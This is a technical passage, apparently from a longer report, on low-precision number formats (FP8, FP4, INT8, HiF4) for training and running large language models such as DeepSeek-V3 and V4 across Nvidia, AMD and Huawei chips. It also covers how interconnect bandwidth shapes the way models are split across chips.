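By a rough count, DeepSeek could not have used much smaller blocks without overloading the CUDA cores. With blocks of 128, the CUDA cores have to do one multiply-and-add step for every 128 in the tensor cores. At the full FP8 rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second, that is about 15 trillion on the CUDA cores, which can do 67 trillion. Blocks of 32, as in MXFP8, would require 62 trillion, and blocks of 16 would require more than the CUDA cores can do. Even at 128, DeepSeek complained that the constant copying limited efficiency.

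#### How well it worked

DeepSeek tested FP8 training on two smaller MoE models, one with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion trained on about 0.9 trillion. In both, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the BF16 loss, a difference DeepSeek considers within the random variation between runs. DeepSeek then trained the full model on 14.8 trillion tokens without returning to an earlier checkpoint. It did not train a BF16 version of the full model for comparison, since that would have required a second full training run.

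This is good evidence that FP8 did no harm, but it shows little about how much time FP8 saved. DeepSeek gives the doubling of speed only as a theoretical figure. Zhao and colleagues put the arithmetic at about 250 billion operations per token, and pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Each chip therefore did about 386 trillion useful operations per second, which is 39 percent of its 16-bit peak and under 20 percent of its FP8 peak. Meta trained Llama 3 without FP8 and reached about the same share of the 16-bit peak. But Llama 3 is not an MoE model and was trained on chips with faster links, so DeepSeek would probably have stayed below 39 percent in BF16.

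### What Blackwell's tensor cores changed

In its report on V3, DeepSeek asked chip makers for tensor cores that accept scales directly and add more precisely. Blackwell's tensor cores accept scales directly and apparently also add more precisely. They read each block's numbers together with their 8-bit scale, multiply the block's partial sum by the scales, and add the result to a 32-bit total. The partial sums no longer have to move to the CUDA cores, which removes the main overhead of DeepSeek's workaround and makes blocks of 32 or 16 practical.

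The precision of the sums is less well documented. According to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (Zhang, 2026), measurements of Blackwell's plain FP8 instruction show 25 binary digits after the point, but nobody appears to have published a measurement for the block-scaled instruction that MXFP8 uses. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* pushed sums of FP8 products on a B200 up to 2²⁴ and checked the results bit by bit. They were consistent with full 32-bit addition, though Nvidia does not guarantee this in its documentation.

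Transformer Engine, Nvidia's library for low-precision training, emulates DeepSeek's FP8 method on Blackwell chips using MXFP8, a format whose scales must be powers of two. The same weights can therefore round differently on Blackwell than on the older Hopper chips.

That matters most in post-training by reinforcement learning, where one program generates answers and another trains the model on them. If the two programs round the weights differently, they are in effect running different models. Zhang tested a setup on B200s in which the training program used power-of-two scales and the generating program used ordinary ones. From the first step, the two programs' predictions for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model differed twice as much as when both used the same MXFP8 weights. Zhang also cites a 688-billion-parameter model that collapsed in training when the two programs used different 8-bit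 formats.

In Zhang's measurements, MXFP8 on both sides shortened each training step of the MoE model by 10.7 percent compared with BF16, but slowed a smaller model with short texts by 5 percent. Converting numbers adds a fixed amount of time to every batch, and the smaller model saved enough time to make up for it only in batches above about 4,500 tokens. These runs lasted at most 60 steps, too few to show any effect on the quality of the finished model.

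### Pre-training in 4 bits

FP4 raises the arithmetic speed further, but rounding to so few values disturbs training much more than FP8 does. Nvidia presented a method for it in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). It has four parts:

- Some layers stay in BF16. Training diverged when Nvidia put every linear layer in FP4, and the last few layers were to blame. It recommends keeping about 15 percent of the layers, mostly at the end, in higher precision.
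- Weights get one scale per 16 × 16 square. The backward pass uses the weight matrix turned on its side, so with 1 × 16 blocks the same weight could round to one value on the way forward and another on the way back. The model would then be learning from the errors of a slightly different model.
- Gradients round at random. Ordinary rounding turns every 0.1 into 0, so small corrections disappear. Stochastic rounding turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into 0 otherwise, which gives the right average.
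- A Hadamard transform spreads out outliers before rounding. It multiplies a group of numbers by a matrix H of plus and minus ones, suitably scaled. For a group of four, it can turn (0, 0, 0, 8) into (4, −4, −4, 4), which needs a smaller scale.

The transform does not change the result of the multiplication, apart from rounding, because HᵀH is the identity matrix:

(HA)ᵀ(HB) = AᵀHᵀHB = AᵀB

Nvidia applies it only to the multiplication that computes changes to the weights. Removing any one of the four parts from the training of a 12-billion-parameter model made the model's loss worse.

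Nvidia later used the same method for a far larger MoE model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). AMD's *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (October 2026) combines most of Nvidia's method with the more widely available format. The table compares the results. A positive gap means the model had a higher loss than the one trained in the wider format.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Compared with | Gap in loss |
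|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | about 2.5% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | stretches in BF16 | under 0.4% on average |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AMD, 2026 | 20 billion | about 2 billion | MXFP4, simulated | BF16 | 0.2% |

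#### What a gap in loss costs

Despite the 1.5 percent gap in loss, the 12-billion-parameter model did about as well as its FP8 counterpart on most tests. It scored 62.58 percent against 62.62 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, though it was nearly three points worse on coding. But the 8-billion-parameter comparison suggests that closing even a small gap takes many more tokens. MXFP4's loss was about one percentage point higher than NVFP4's, and it needed 36 percent more tokens to catch up. At that rate, which is a rough estimate from a single model, closing a gap of 1.5 percent would take more than 50 percent more tokens, and closing one of 0.4 percent would take about 13 percent more. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training removes much of the gap with less extra computation.

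Nvidia got the low figure for the largest model by taking copies of it after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, training each in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens, and comparing the losses. This shows how much a switch to BF16 would recover. The figure may be too low, because a model trained in BF16 from the start, which Nvidia did not test, might have done better still.

That run also diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia tried to save time by summing some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. BF16 has too few digits for very small contributions, and going back to FP32 fixed the problem. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching every number to BF16 did not stop it, but starting to lower the learning rate earlier did, and Nvidia ended the run at 20 trillion tokens. FP4 was therefore not sustaining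 the second divergence, though the earlier FP4 training could have contributed to it.

AMD's result has the smallest gap in the table, but its run was by far the shortest. AMD's addition to the method handles weights near a rounding boundary. A weight that drifts between 2.49 and 2.51 hardly moves, but its FP4 value keeps jumping between 2 and 3. Every 200 steps, the method finds weights whose rounded values have moved more than four times as far as the weights have, and sets them to their rounded values. This cut the extra steps needed to reach a target loss from 20 percent to 5 percent.

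The 5 percent figure equals one interval between loss checks, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. AMD also lists two losses for its BF16 baseline in a related test, 3.365 and 3.371. If those are from two runs of the same setup, the difference between them is about as large as the 0.007 gap between MXFP4 and BF16. The result is encouraging for MXFP4, which chips from several makers can support, but training on about 2 billion tokens is too short a test to show whether the method holds up over trillions.

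#### How much time FP4 saves

*Dory1.0-4B* (November 2026) is one of the few papers to report the actual speed of a long FP4 run. It describes a small model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 before a final stretch in BF16, and reports a speedup of about 20 percent over BF16. The speedup would be the same if FP4 made a little over a fifth of the work four times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Attention, the optimizer and communication do not speed up, and converting the numbers takes time. The model kept none of its first or last layers in higher precision, so Nvidia's rule about the last layers may not apply to every design.

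The techniques that keep FP4 accurate also slow it down. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model on a GB200 processed 3,212 tokens per second with Hadamard transforms and with 16 matrices near the end kept in BF16. Without either, it processed 3,894, or 21 percent more. These figures exclude the optimizer and all communication between chips, so the difference in a full training run would be smaller.

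For pre-training, a developer without FP4 circuits has so far lost less than the peak rates suggest. A gain of 20 percent over BF16 is far below the fourfold difference in peak rates, and a Hopper owner can narrow the gap further by using FP8. The gain will probably grow as software improves and developers learn which safeguards they can drop. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), an October comparison of methods on medium-sized models, leaves open whether its conclusions apply to larger runs or to post-training.

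### DeepSeek-V4's 4-bit weights

DeepSeek used FP4 differently in its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two MoE models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek introduced FP4 only during post-training, mainly for the experts' weights. The aim was to let people later run the models with 4-bit weights without losing quality. Rounding the weights of a finished model does some damage, but quantization-aware training applies the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it.

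Each training step handles the expert weights as follows:

1. The optimizer keeps a master copy in FP32.
2. The software rounds this copy to MXFP4, with one scale per 32 weights.
3. It converts the FP4 values to FP8.
4. The chip does the multiplications in FP8, with the method DeepSeek already had.
5. The corrections go straight to the FP32 copy, as if the rounding had not happened. Rounding is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its true slope would give the optimizer nothing to work with.

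The third step loses no information. An FP4 value has at most two significant binary digits, and E4M3 has room for four. E4M3 also has two more exponent bits, which can represent the differences between the small blocks' scales. For example, a value of 3 in a block with a scale of 1/8 becomes 0.375, which E4M3 represents exactly. This works as long as the largest scale within a 128 × 128 block is no more than about 16,000 times the smallest, and DeepSeek checked that its weights stay within that limit.

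This kind of training is no faster than before, because the multiplications are in FP8. The benefit comes when the model generates text, for users or in reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek then uses the real 4-bit weights. If the experts held all 1.6 trillion parameters, the weights would take up about 850 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each, against 1,600 at 8 bits. The 4-bit version would fit in one server with eight H200s, while the 8-bit version would need two such servers. The chip also reads about half as many bytes of expert weights per token, which speeds up generation when memory bandwidth is the limit.

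Even chips with FP4 circuits do not speed up the arithmetic here, because only the weights are in FP4. The activations are in FP8, and DeepSeek notes that existing hardware has the same peak rate for FP4 × FP8 as for FP8 × FP8. The mixed multiplication needs fewer one-bit products, and DeepSeek estimates that future hardware designed for it could be a third more efficient.

One smaller part of the model does multiply FP4 by FP4. Before the attention step, an "indexer" scores earlier tokens to select which ones the model will attend to. DeepSeek stores and multiplies the indexer's queries and keys in FP4, so this part can benefit from Blackwell's FP4 circuits.

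## Using low-precision models on chips without the format

DeepSeek released V4's weights in FP4 and FP8, and neither an A100 nor an Ascend 910C can compute in those formats. Such chips can still run the model. The low-precision weights still save memory and, when memory bandwidth limits speed, some time. The chips lose the faster arithmetic unless they can use another low-precision format in place of FP8.

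### Converting weights on the fly

The usual method is to keep the weights packed in 4 bits in the chip's main memory and unpack them just before use. A kernel loads a small block of weights into the memory inside the processor and converts it to a format the chip supports, such as BF16. It then multiplies the block by the activations and discards the unpacked copy, so main memory never holds the full 16-bit matrix.

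*LiquidGEMM* (2025), which presents a kernel of this kind for Nvidia chips, splits the time into loading, converting and multiplying. If the chip loads one block while it works on another, then roughly

time = the larger of (loading) and (converting + multiplying)

An Ascend 910B can do 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 1.6 terabytes per second, according to *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026). Loading a billion weights therefore takes 1.25 milliseconds at 16 bits each and 0.31 milliseconds at 4 bits. Multiplying by those weights takes two billion operations per token, or 0.0053 milliseconds. The table leaves out the time spent on conversion.

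| Tokens processed together | Multiplying (ms) | Total with 16-bit weights (ms) | Total with 4-bit weights (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 1.25 | 0.34 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 0.68 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.0 |
| 4,096 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 1.0 |

The first row shows the case of a single user waiting for the next token, and the last shows a long prompt or a small piece of a training batch. The gain disappears at about 235 tokens, because above that the arithmetic takes longer than loading the weights, even at 16 bits.

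For an MoE model, the gain persists with many more users. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, sends each token to 6 of the 256 experts in a layer. With 64 users, each expert gets 1.5 tokens on average, and it would take about 10,000 users to raise that average to 235.

Conversion can use up much of the gain. On Apple's M4 Max, which has no FP8 circuits, *Rigel* (2026) measured FP8 matrix multiplication at 87 to 94 percent of the 16-bit speed. Arithmetic speed was the limit in that test, so unpacking only added time. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (2026) tested a 4-bit format with 16 unevenly spaced values, which the standard kernel decodes with a series of comparisons. Conversion took 21 to 40 percent of the total time.

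On Huawei's chips, the cube cores, which multiply matrices, cannot convert number formats, so separate vector cores have to do it. On the Ascend 910, the two kinds of core can exchange data only through main memory. *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (He, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that unpacks 4-bit integers on the vector cores, writes the 16-bit results to memory and reads them back into the cube cores. The kernel was at most 1.48 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit multiplication, compared with a theoretical 4 times.

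Even a 1.48x speedup is surprisingly good. For each weight, the kernel reads half a byte, writes two bytes and then reads two bytes, while ordinary 16-bit multiplication only reads two, so the 4-bit version should be slower. Probably either a cache absorbed part of the traffic or the 16-bit version in the comparison was poorly tuned for these matrices. Either way, 4-bit weights on this chip mainly help fit a larger model into memory.

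### DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD chips from 2021

The most detailed test of a new model on an old chip is reported in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, September 2026). Huang ran the model on a server with four AMD MI250 cards, a design from 2021. Each card has two processor dies with about 64 gigabytes of memory each, and all eight dies jointly ran one copy of the model. The MI250's matrix circuits handle 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers, but not FP4.

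V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. In 16 bits the weights would take up 568 gigabytes, slightly more than the roughly 550 gigabytes available on the server. Huang kept the original FP4 and FP8 files, which left enough room for the model's working data.

The software used the integer circuits to generate text. Doubling any FP4 value gives an integer no larger than 12, so converting the weights to integers loses no precision. The software rounded the activations to 8-bit integers in groups of 32, multiplied them by the integer weights and applied the scales afterwards. For long prompts, it instead expanded each layer's expert weights to BF16, because one conversion then serves thousands of tokens.

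| Concurrent users | Tokens per second, all users active | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second over whole requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| 32 | 1,041.8 | 32.6 | 689.7 |
| 64 | 1,327.1 | 20.7 | 829.7 |

The last column includes the time spent processing the prompts, which were about 512 tokens long, and the period at the end when some users had already finished. In a separate test with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the server processed around 10,400 prompt tokens per second, or about 270 trillion useful operations per second. That is a little under a fifth of the four cards' 16-bit peak.

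These speeds are usable for a chip with no FP4 circuits, but the memory bandwidth would allow faster ones. Together, the four cards can read about 13 terabytes per second. Even at a full byte per active parameter, reading the weights for one token should take about 1 millisecond, but each token took 11 milliseconds with one user. Huang attributes the rest of the time to unpacking, handling scales, rounding activations, sorting tokens by expert, synchronizing the dies and running matrices too small to keep the chip busy, but did not measure how much each contributed.

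The changes that increased speed the most had little to do with number formats. In an earlier version on four dies, the largest increase, from 25.5 to 60.2 tokens per second, came with a faster routine for adding up the dies' partial results. Huang raised the speed for 32 users with prompts of about 8,000 tokens from 170 to 611 tokens per second by skipping parts of the attention calculation that contained no tokens.

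Huang tested conversion directly by expanding the FP4 weights to 8-bit integers in advance, so that the chip no longer had to unpack them during each multiplication. This slowed one of the expert multiplications from 7.23 to 10.45 milliseconds, because reading twice as many bytes added more time than skipping the unpacking saved.

The evidence that the model's answers were unaffected is weaker. Huang checked individual calculations and a few short answers but did not run a quality benchmark. An early version reached about 60 tokens per second with a kernel that produced wrong results.

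### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on newer chips

Having the circuits does not guarantee that a developer can use them. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an article for the research company SemiAnalysis, tracked how fast the larger V4 model ran on different chips from its release in late April. Nvidia's Blackwell chips could use the original FP4 and FP8 weights at once. Two chips needed a version converted entirely to FP8:

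- Nvidia's H200 has no FP4 circuits. It could in principle store the experts in FP4 and unpack them to FP8 without loss, as DeepSeek's training software does, so its need for the larger version came from the available software as well as from the chip.
- AMD's MI355X does have FP4 circuits, but its software could not load the original weights on release day.

On that first day the MI355X produced only 1 or 2 tokens per second per user. AMD's engineers increased its total throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. FP4 weights started working during that time and reduced memory traffic, but Shan and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to replacing generic fallback code with proper kernels. Until one of those kernels was added, the MI355X was slower than the H200 despite its FP4 circuits.

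Software mattered on Nvidia's chips too. By June 5, the B200's output at 50 tokens per second for each user had risen from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. Shan and colleagues allow 2.17 kilowatts for each chip, so output per chip rose from about 650 to nearly 1,100 tokens per second.

The contribution of FP4 arithmetic is unclear. Shan and colleagues first credit the largest improvement on the GB300, a rack-scale Blackwell system, to a kernel with both weights and activations in FP4, but then say the gain came entirely from changing how the system divides the work. The article does not include a test that would isolate the effect of FP4 by running the same software on the same chip with FP4 and FP8 activations.

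### 8-bit integers in place of FP8

Converting on the fly does not speed up the arithmetic, but a chip without FP8 may have another fast 8-bit format. The A100 and Huawei's 910 series multiply 8-bit integers (INT8) at twice their 16-bit rate. For one version of the 910B, *AscendFHE* (2026) lists peaks of 590 trillion operations per second in INT8 and 295 trillion in 16 bits.

INT8 values are evenly spaced, while floating-point values are packed more densely near zero. If the largest number in a group is 127, INT8 rounds 100.4 to 100, while FP8's E4M3 format rounds it to 104. But INT8 rounds 0.4 to 0, while E4M3 rounds it to 0.406. Integers are therefore better when the numbers in a group are similar in size, and floating point is better when a few are much larger than the rest.

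*INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the rounding errors of INT8 and FP8 using the ratio of the largest number in a group to the group's root-mean-square, a kind of average size. With one power-of-two scale for every 32 numbers, INT8 has the smaller error if this ratio is below 7.55. In data from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, three-quarters of the matrices had an average ratio below 2.96. At that ratio, INT8's typical error is about 2.5 times smaller than FP8's, according to the paper's formulas.

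At 4 bits the result reverses. Integers do better only when the ratio is below 2.04, and every matrix was above that. With Nvidia's smaller blocks of 16 and a Hadamard transform to spread out the outliers, 4-bit integers could again do better. Chen and colleagues, several of whom work at ByteDance, also trained models in INT8 with almost no loss of quality. They first had to exclude the value −128, which has no positive counterpart and so biased the gradients. They argue that chip makers should put more effort into integer formats.

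Those results assume a scale for every small block. When Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on the Ascend 910C in 2025, they used much larger groups, with one scale per token for activations and one per output channel for weights. In Chen and colleagues' data, a quarter of the matrices had ratios above 11.97 at that group size, which favors FP8. Huawei dealt with this without retraining the model. It transformed the weights and activations to reduce outliers before rounding, and kept sensitive parts such as normalization in 16 or 32 bits.

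Huawei compared the INT8 model with the version DeepSeek offered online on 16 tests and found little loss of accuracy. The largest drop was 0.73 points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese. The INT8 model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro (83.91 against 83.82) and on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition (78.96 against 78.12).

Huawei reported that each 910C processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second. It also reported 1,943 output tokens per second for each chip, with 96 requests per chip and just under 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens. DeepSeek had reported 1,850 output tokens per second for each H800 in ordinary service and 2,325 in a controlled test with 128 requests. The 910C's output speed is therefore in the same range, although its peak 8-bit speed is about three-quarters of the H800's. Huawei's output figure assumes that the model accepts 70 percent of the extra tokens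 that a small helper module predicts. Huawei expects INT8 to be several times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but it did not test the number format separately, so the gain from INT8 alone is unknown.

### New formats for Chinese chips

The other response is to build chips with the missing circuits. On August 21, 2025, DeepSeek released V3.1 and said it used a "UE8M0 FP8" scale. According to Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*, the company added in a comment that the format was for the next generation of Chinese chips. Fortune (2025) interpreted the choice as a sign that DeepSeek wanted to depend less on Nvidia.

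UE8M0 is the format of the scale factors, not the weights. It is unsigned, with eight exponent bits and no mantissa bits, so it can represent only powers of two. The open MXFP8 standard uses the same format for its scale factors. UE8M0 also works on Nvidia's chips, so DeepSeek could prepare its models for new hardware and still run them on Nvidia's.

DeepSeek made a similar choice for its later 4-bit work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that the indexer, which selects earlier tokens for attention, uses MXFP4 to support as many chips as possible. Other formats were more accurate in DeepSeek's experiments. For the main store of data about earlier tokens, DeepSeek used a more accurate format close to NVFP4. Any chip can use this format because it unpacks the data before the attention calculation and never multiplies in FP4. The stored data takes up nearly half the space of the FP8 version.

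The Ascend 950 is Huawei's first chip with native support for such formats. Huawei's 2025 roadmap lists FP8, MXFP8, MXFP4 and HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, for it. In the roadmap, the later Ascend 960 adds HiF4, the 4-bit equivalent.

HiF8 varies the split between exponent and mantissa bits from one number to the next. Numbers near 1 get three mantissa bits, as in E4M3, and very large or small ones get fewer. HiF8 values run from 2⁻²² to 2¹⁵, about twice as many powers of two as E4M3 covers, so training in HiF8 often doesn't need block scaling.

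*HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HiF4, which gives each block of 64 numbers one 8-bit scale. Within the block, each group of eight has an extra bit that can double its values, and each group of four has another. Each 4-bit number has a sign and a size from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. A group of four with neither doubling keeps those steps, while one with both reaches 7 in steps of 1, so an outlier mainly reduces the precision of the few numbers next to it. The scale and doubling bits together add half a bit per number, the same overhead as in NVFP4. On normally distributed random numbers, NVFP4's mean squared error was 1.32 times HiF4's, and MXFP4's was 1.89 times HiF4's.

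*Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), from another Huawei team, tested the formats on already trained models. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the BF16 score, with both weights and activations rounded and no further correction.

| Format | Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | openPangu-7B (Huawei) |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 100.2 | 99.5 |
| MXFP8 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
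| HiF8 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
| INT4 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| MXFP4 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| NVFP4 | 97.1 | 94.3 |
| HiF4 | 96.5 | 97.0 |

The results for all the 8-bit formats are close to those for BF16, which supports using INT8 where FP8 is missing. INT4's very poor result is less informative, because INT4 used a single scale for each token or channel, while the other 4-bit formats used one for every 16 to 64 numbers. MXFP4's weak result matters more for the Ascend 950, because MXFP4 is the only 4-bit format listed for that chip.

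These papers measure accuracy, not speed. Based on an analysis of a circuit design, Luo and colleagues estimate that HiF4 would need about a third of the extra chip area that NVFP4 needs, and about 10 percent less power. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* repeats the estimate and states that its own experiments did not measure area, power or throughput.

The Ascend 950's FP8 and FP4 speeds are also only announced peaks. Shan and colleagues published a trace of the chip running V4-Flash, which shows that the software works, but they left the speed comparison with Nvidia's chips for a later article. The 950's FP8 peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second is below the 910C's INT8 peak of roughly 1,500 trillion. For 8-bit work, the main benefit of the new circuits is therefore that developers don't have to convert models to integers. The FP4 peak is higher, but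 DeepSeek-V4 would use little of it because its activations are in FP8.

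## Chip-to-chip bandwidth and how models are split across chips

DeepSeek-V3 is too large for one chip, so it has to be split across several, which exchange intermediate results as they run it. How much they exchange, and how often, depends on how the developer splits the model. Slow links make some ways of splitting a model impractical and hardly affect others.

### Ways to split a model

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text. The groups exchange their corrections to the weights once per training step. A step can last many seconds, so a slow network is usually good enough. Three other methods split the model itself:

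- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. When a chip has finished its layers, it sends each token's intermediate results to the chip with the next layers. It sends little, but chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.
- Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among several chips. Every chip computes a part of the result for every token, and the chips have to add up their parts before they can continue, usually twice per layer.
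- Expert parallelism puts the experts of an MoE layer on different chips. Each such layer needs two exchanges. Dispatch sends a token's data to the chips that hold its experts, and combine brings the results back.

The table applies these methods to DeepSeek-V3, which represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers and has experts in 58 of its 61 layers. The amounts are totals across all the chips for one token's forward pass. They assume 16-bit numbers, except for dispatch, which uses FP8 as DeepSeek did.

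| Method | Exchanges per token | Data sent per token | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, 16 stages | 15 | 0.2 MB | slow network is enough |
| Expert, 8 experts per token | 116 | 10 MB | fast links, or a slow network with workarounds |
| Tensor, 8 chips | 122 | 25 MB | fast links |

Communication in tensor parallelism is also the hardest to overlap with other work, because a chip can't start the next multiplication until it has the sum. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where the chips can communicate over NVLink.

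### How DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800

Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, or from 450 to 200 in each direction. DeepSeek got about 160 of those 200 in practice. Each chip also had its own InfiniBand card, which moves 50 gigabytes per second to and from other servers. DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip.

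DeepSeek-V3 used no tensor parallelism in training because NVLink bandwidth was limited, according to Zhao and colleagues. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. By a rough estimate, if eight chips shared every layer, each would do about 150 million operations per token per layer, which takes 0.15 microseconds at the 16-bit peak. Each would also send about 50 kilobytes, which takes 0.11 microseconds on an H100 but 0.25 on an H800, so the H800s would spend more time sending data than calculating.

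Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold whole matrices, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. For example, it recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, and it kept an averaged copy of the weights in the servers' ordinary memory.

#### The routing limit

An MoE router normally picks the experts with the highest scores, wherever they are. V3's router first picks servers. It adds up the token's two highest expert scores on each of the eight servers and keeps the four servers with the highest sums. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts on those four servers.

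Each token crosses InfiniBand only once per server. It goes to the chip in the same position on the other server, and that chip passes it on over NVLink to the chips with the chosen experts. Together with the four-server limit, this halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic, from eight copies of a token to four. The limit itself typically saves less. If tokens chose their experts at random, the eight experts would be on 5.3 servers on average, so sending one copy per server would already save a third of the traffic, and the limit would save a quarter of the rest.

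According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, NVLink can forward each arriving token to 3.2 experts per server without causing delays. V3 needs only two per server on average, so NVLink was not the bottleneck in this exchange, and an H100's faster links would have helped little.

Restricting the router could make a model worse, since the best expert may be on a server the token cannot reach. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek checked the effect on accuracy in smaller models, but give no figure. DeepSeek dropped the limit in V4 and redesigned how it splits the model to keep training efficient.

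#### DualPipe

Even so, the exchanges between servers take about as long as the computation. A chip that did one after the other would sit idle about half the time. DualPipe, DeepSeek's training schedule, has each chip work on two small batches at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. While the chip computes attention or experts for one batch, it dispatches or combines tokens for the other.

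DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline to keep both directions supplied. The chips at each end therefore hold both the model's first and last layers, and the cluster holds two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek had enough memory for the second copy because the experts, which make up most of the model, were already spread over 64 chips.

DualPipe also reduces the idle time in the pipeline. With P stages, the idle time is

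ordinary schedule: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass, and FB is the time for one of each overlapped. W is the time for the part of the backward pass that computes weight updates, which can wait until a chip is otherwise idle. If F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and FB is 3, then with 16 stages DualPipe cuts the idle time from 45 units to 14. An earlier schedule that also postpones the weight updates cuts it to 15, so DualPipe's main advantage is hiding communication.

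#### What the workarounds cost and achieved

Communication takes up part of the chip as well as time. An H800 has 132 processor blocks (streaming multiprocessors), and DeepSeek used 20 of them, or 15 percent, to forward tokens and add up returning results. It wrote some custom code for this in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. The tensor cores in those 20 blocks went unused, and DeepSeek has asked chip makers for separate circuits to handle the communication.

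DeepSeek also tried to shrink the messages between chips. It dispatched data in FP8 but returned the results in BF16 because they needed more precision. It designed a 10-bit logarithmic format that did about as well as BF16, but dropped it because the H800 has no circuits for it and converting the numbers would have added 50 to 100 percent overhead to the exchange.

With all the workarounds in place, 2,048 H800s processed 273 billion tokens a day. Each training step took 19.9 seconds, including about 2 seconds when chips were idle in the pipeline. Zhao and colleagues put MFU at 43.7 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 432 trillion operations per second per chip. This "non-causal" figure includes the half of the attention calculation that involves later tokens, which a language model doesn't use. Without that half, MFU is 38.9 percent, consistent with the 39 percent implied by the total chip-hours.

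The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so the time it still lost to the slower links is unknown.

### The limit on tokens per second

Slow links are a bigger problem when a model generates text for users. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts (the eight that the router picks and one that every token uses), with 1 byte per number on the way out and 2 on the way back. Over InfiniBand, one round of dispatch and combine then takes

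(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers / 50 GB/s = 120.96 microseconds

Here too, the chips alternate between two batches, computing for one while they communicate for the other. The network has to carry data for both, so each layer takes at least twice as long, or 241.92 microseconds. The 61 layers take at least 14.76 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second.

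NVLink in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack moves 900 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction. At that rate, one exchange takes 6.72 microseconds and the exchanges for all the layers take 0.82 milliseconds, which raises the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second.

Both numbers are theoretical. The 67 tokens per second is too low, and the other number is too high. If a developer gives each chip 8 tokens instead of 32, the formula allows about 270 tokens per second, but the same chips then serve a quarter as many users. V3 can also draft an extra token in each pass, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast in DeepSeek's service.

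The figure of 1,200 tokens per second is too high because it leaves out fixed delays, such as the time chips spend confirming that data has arrived. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these delays accounted for most of the time small exchanges took. On eight B300s with 16 tokens per chip, dispatch and combine took 21 microseconds with Nvidia's newest method, although moving the data alone would take less than 2. At 21 microseconds per exchange, DeepSeek's formula gives about 380 tokens per second.

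#### Measured speeds

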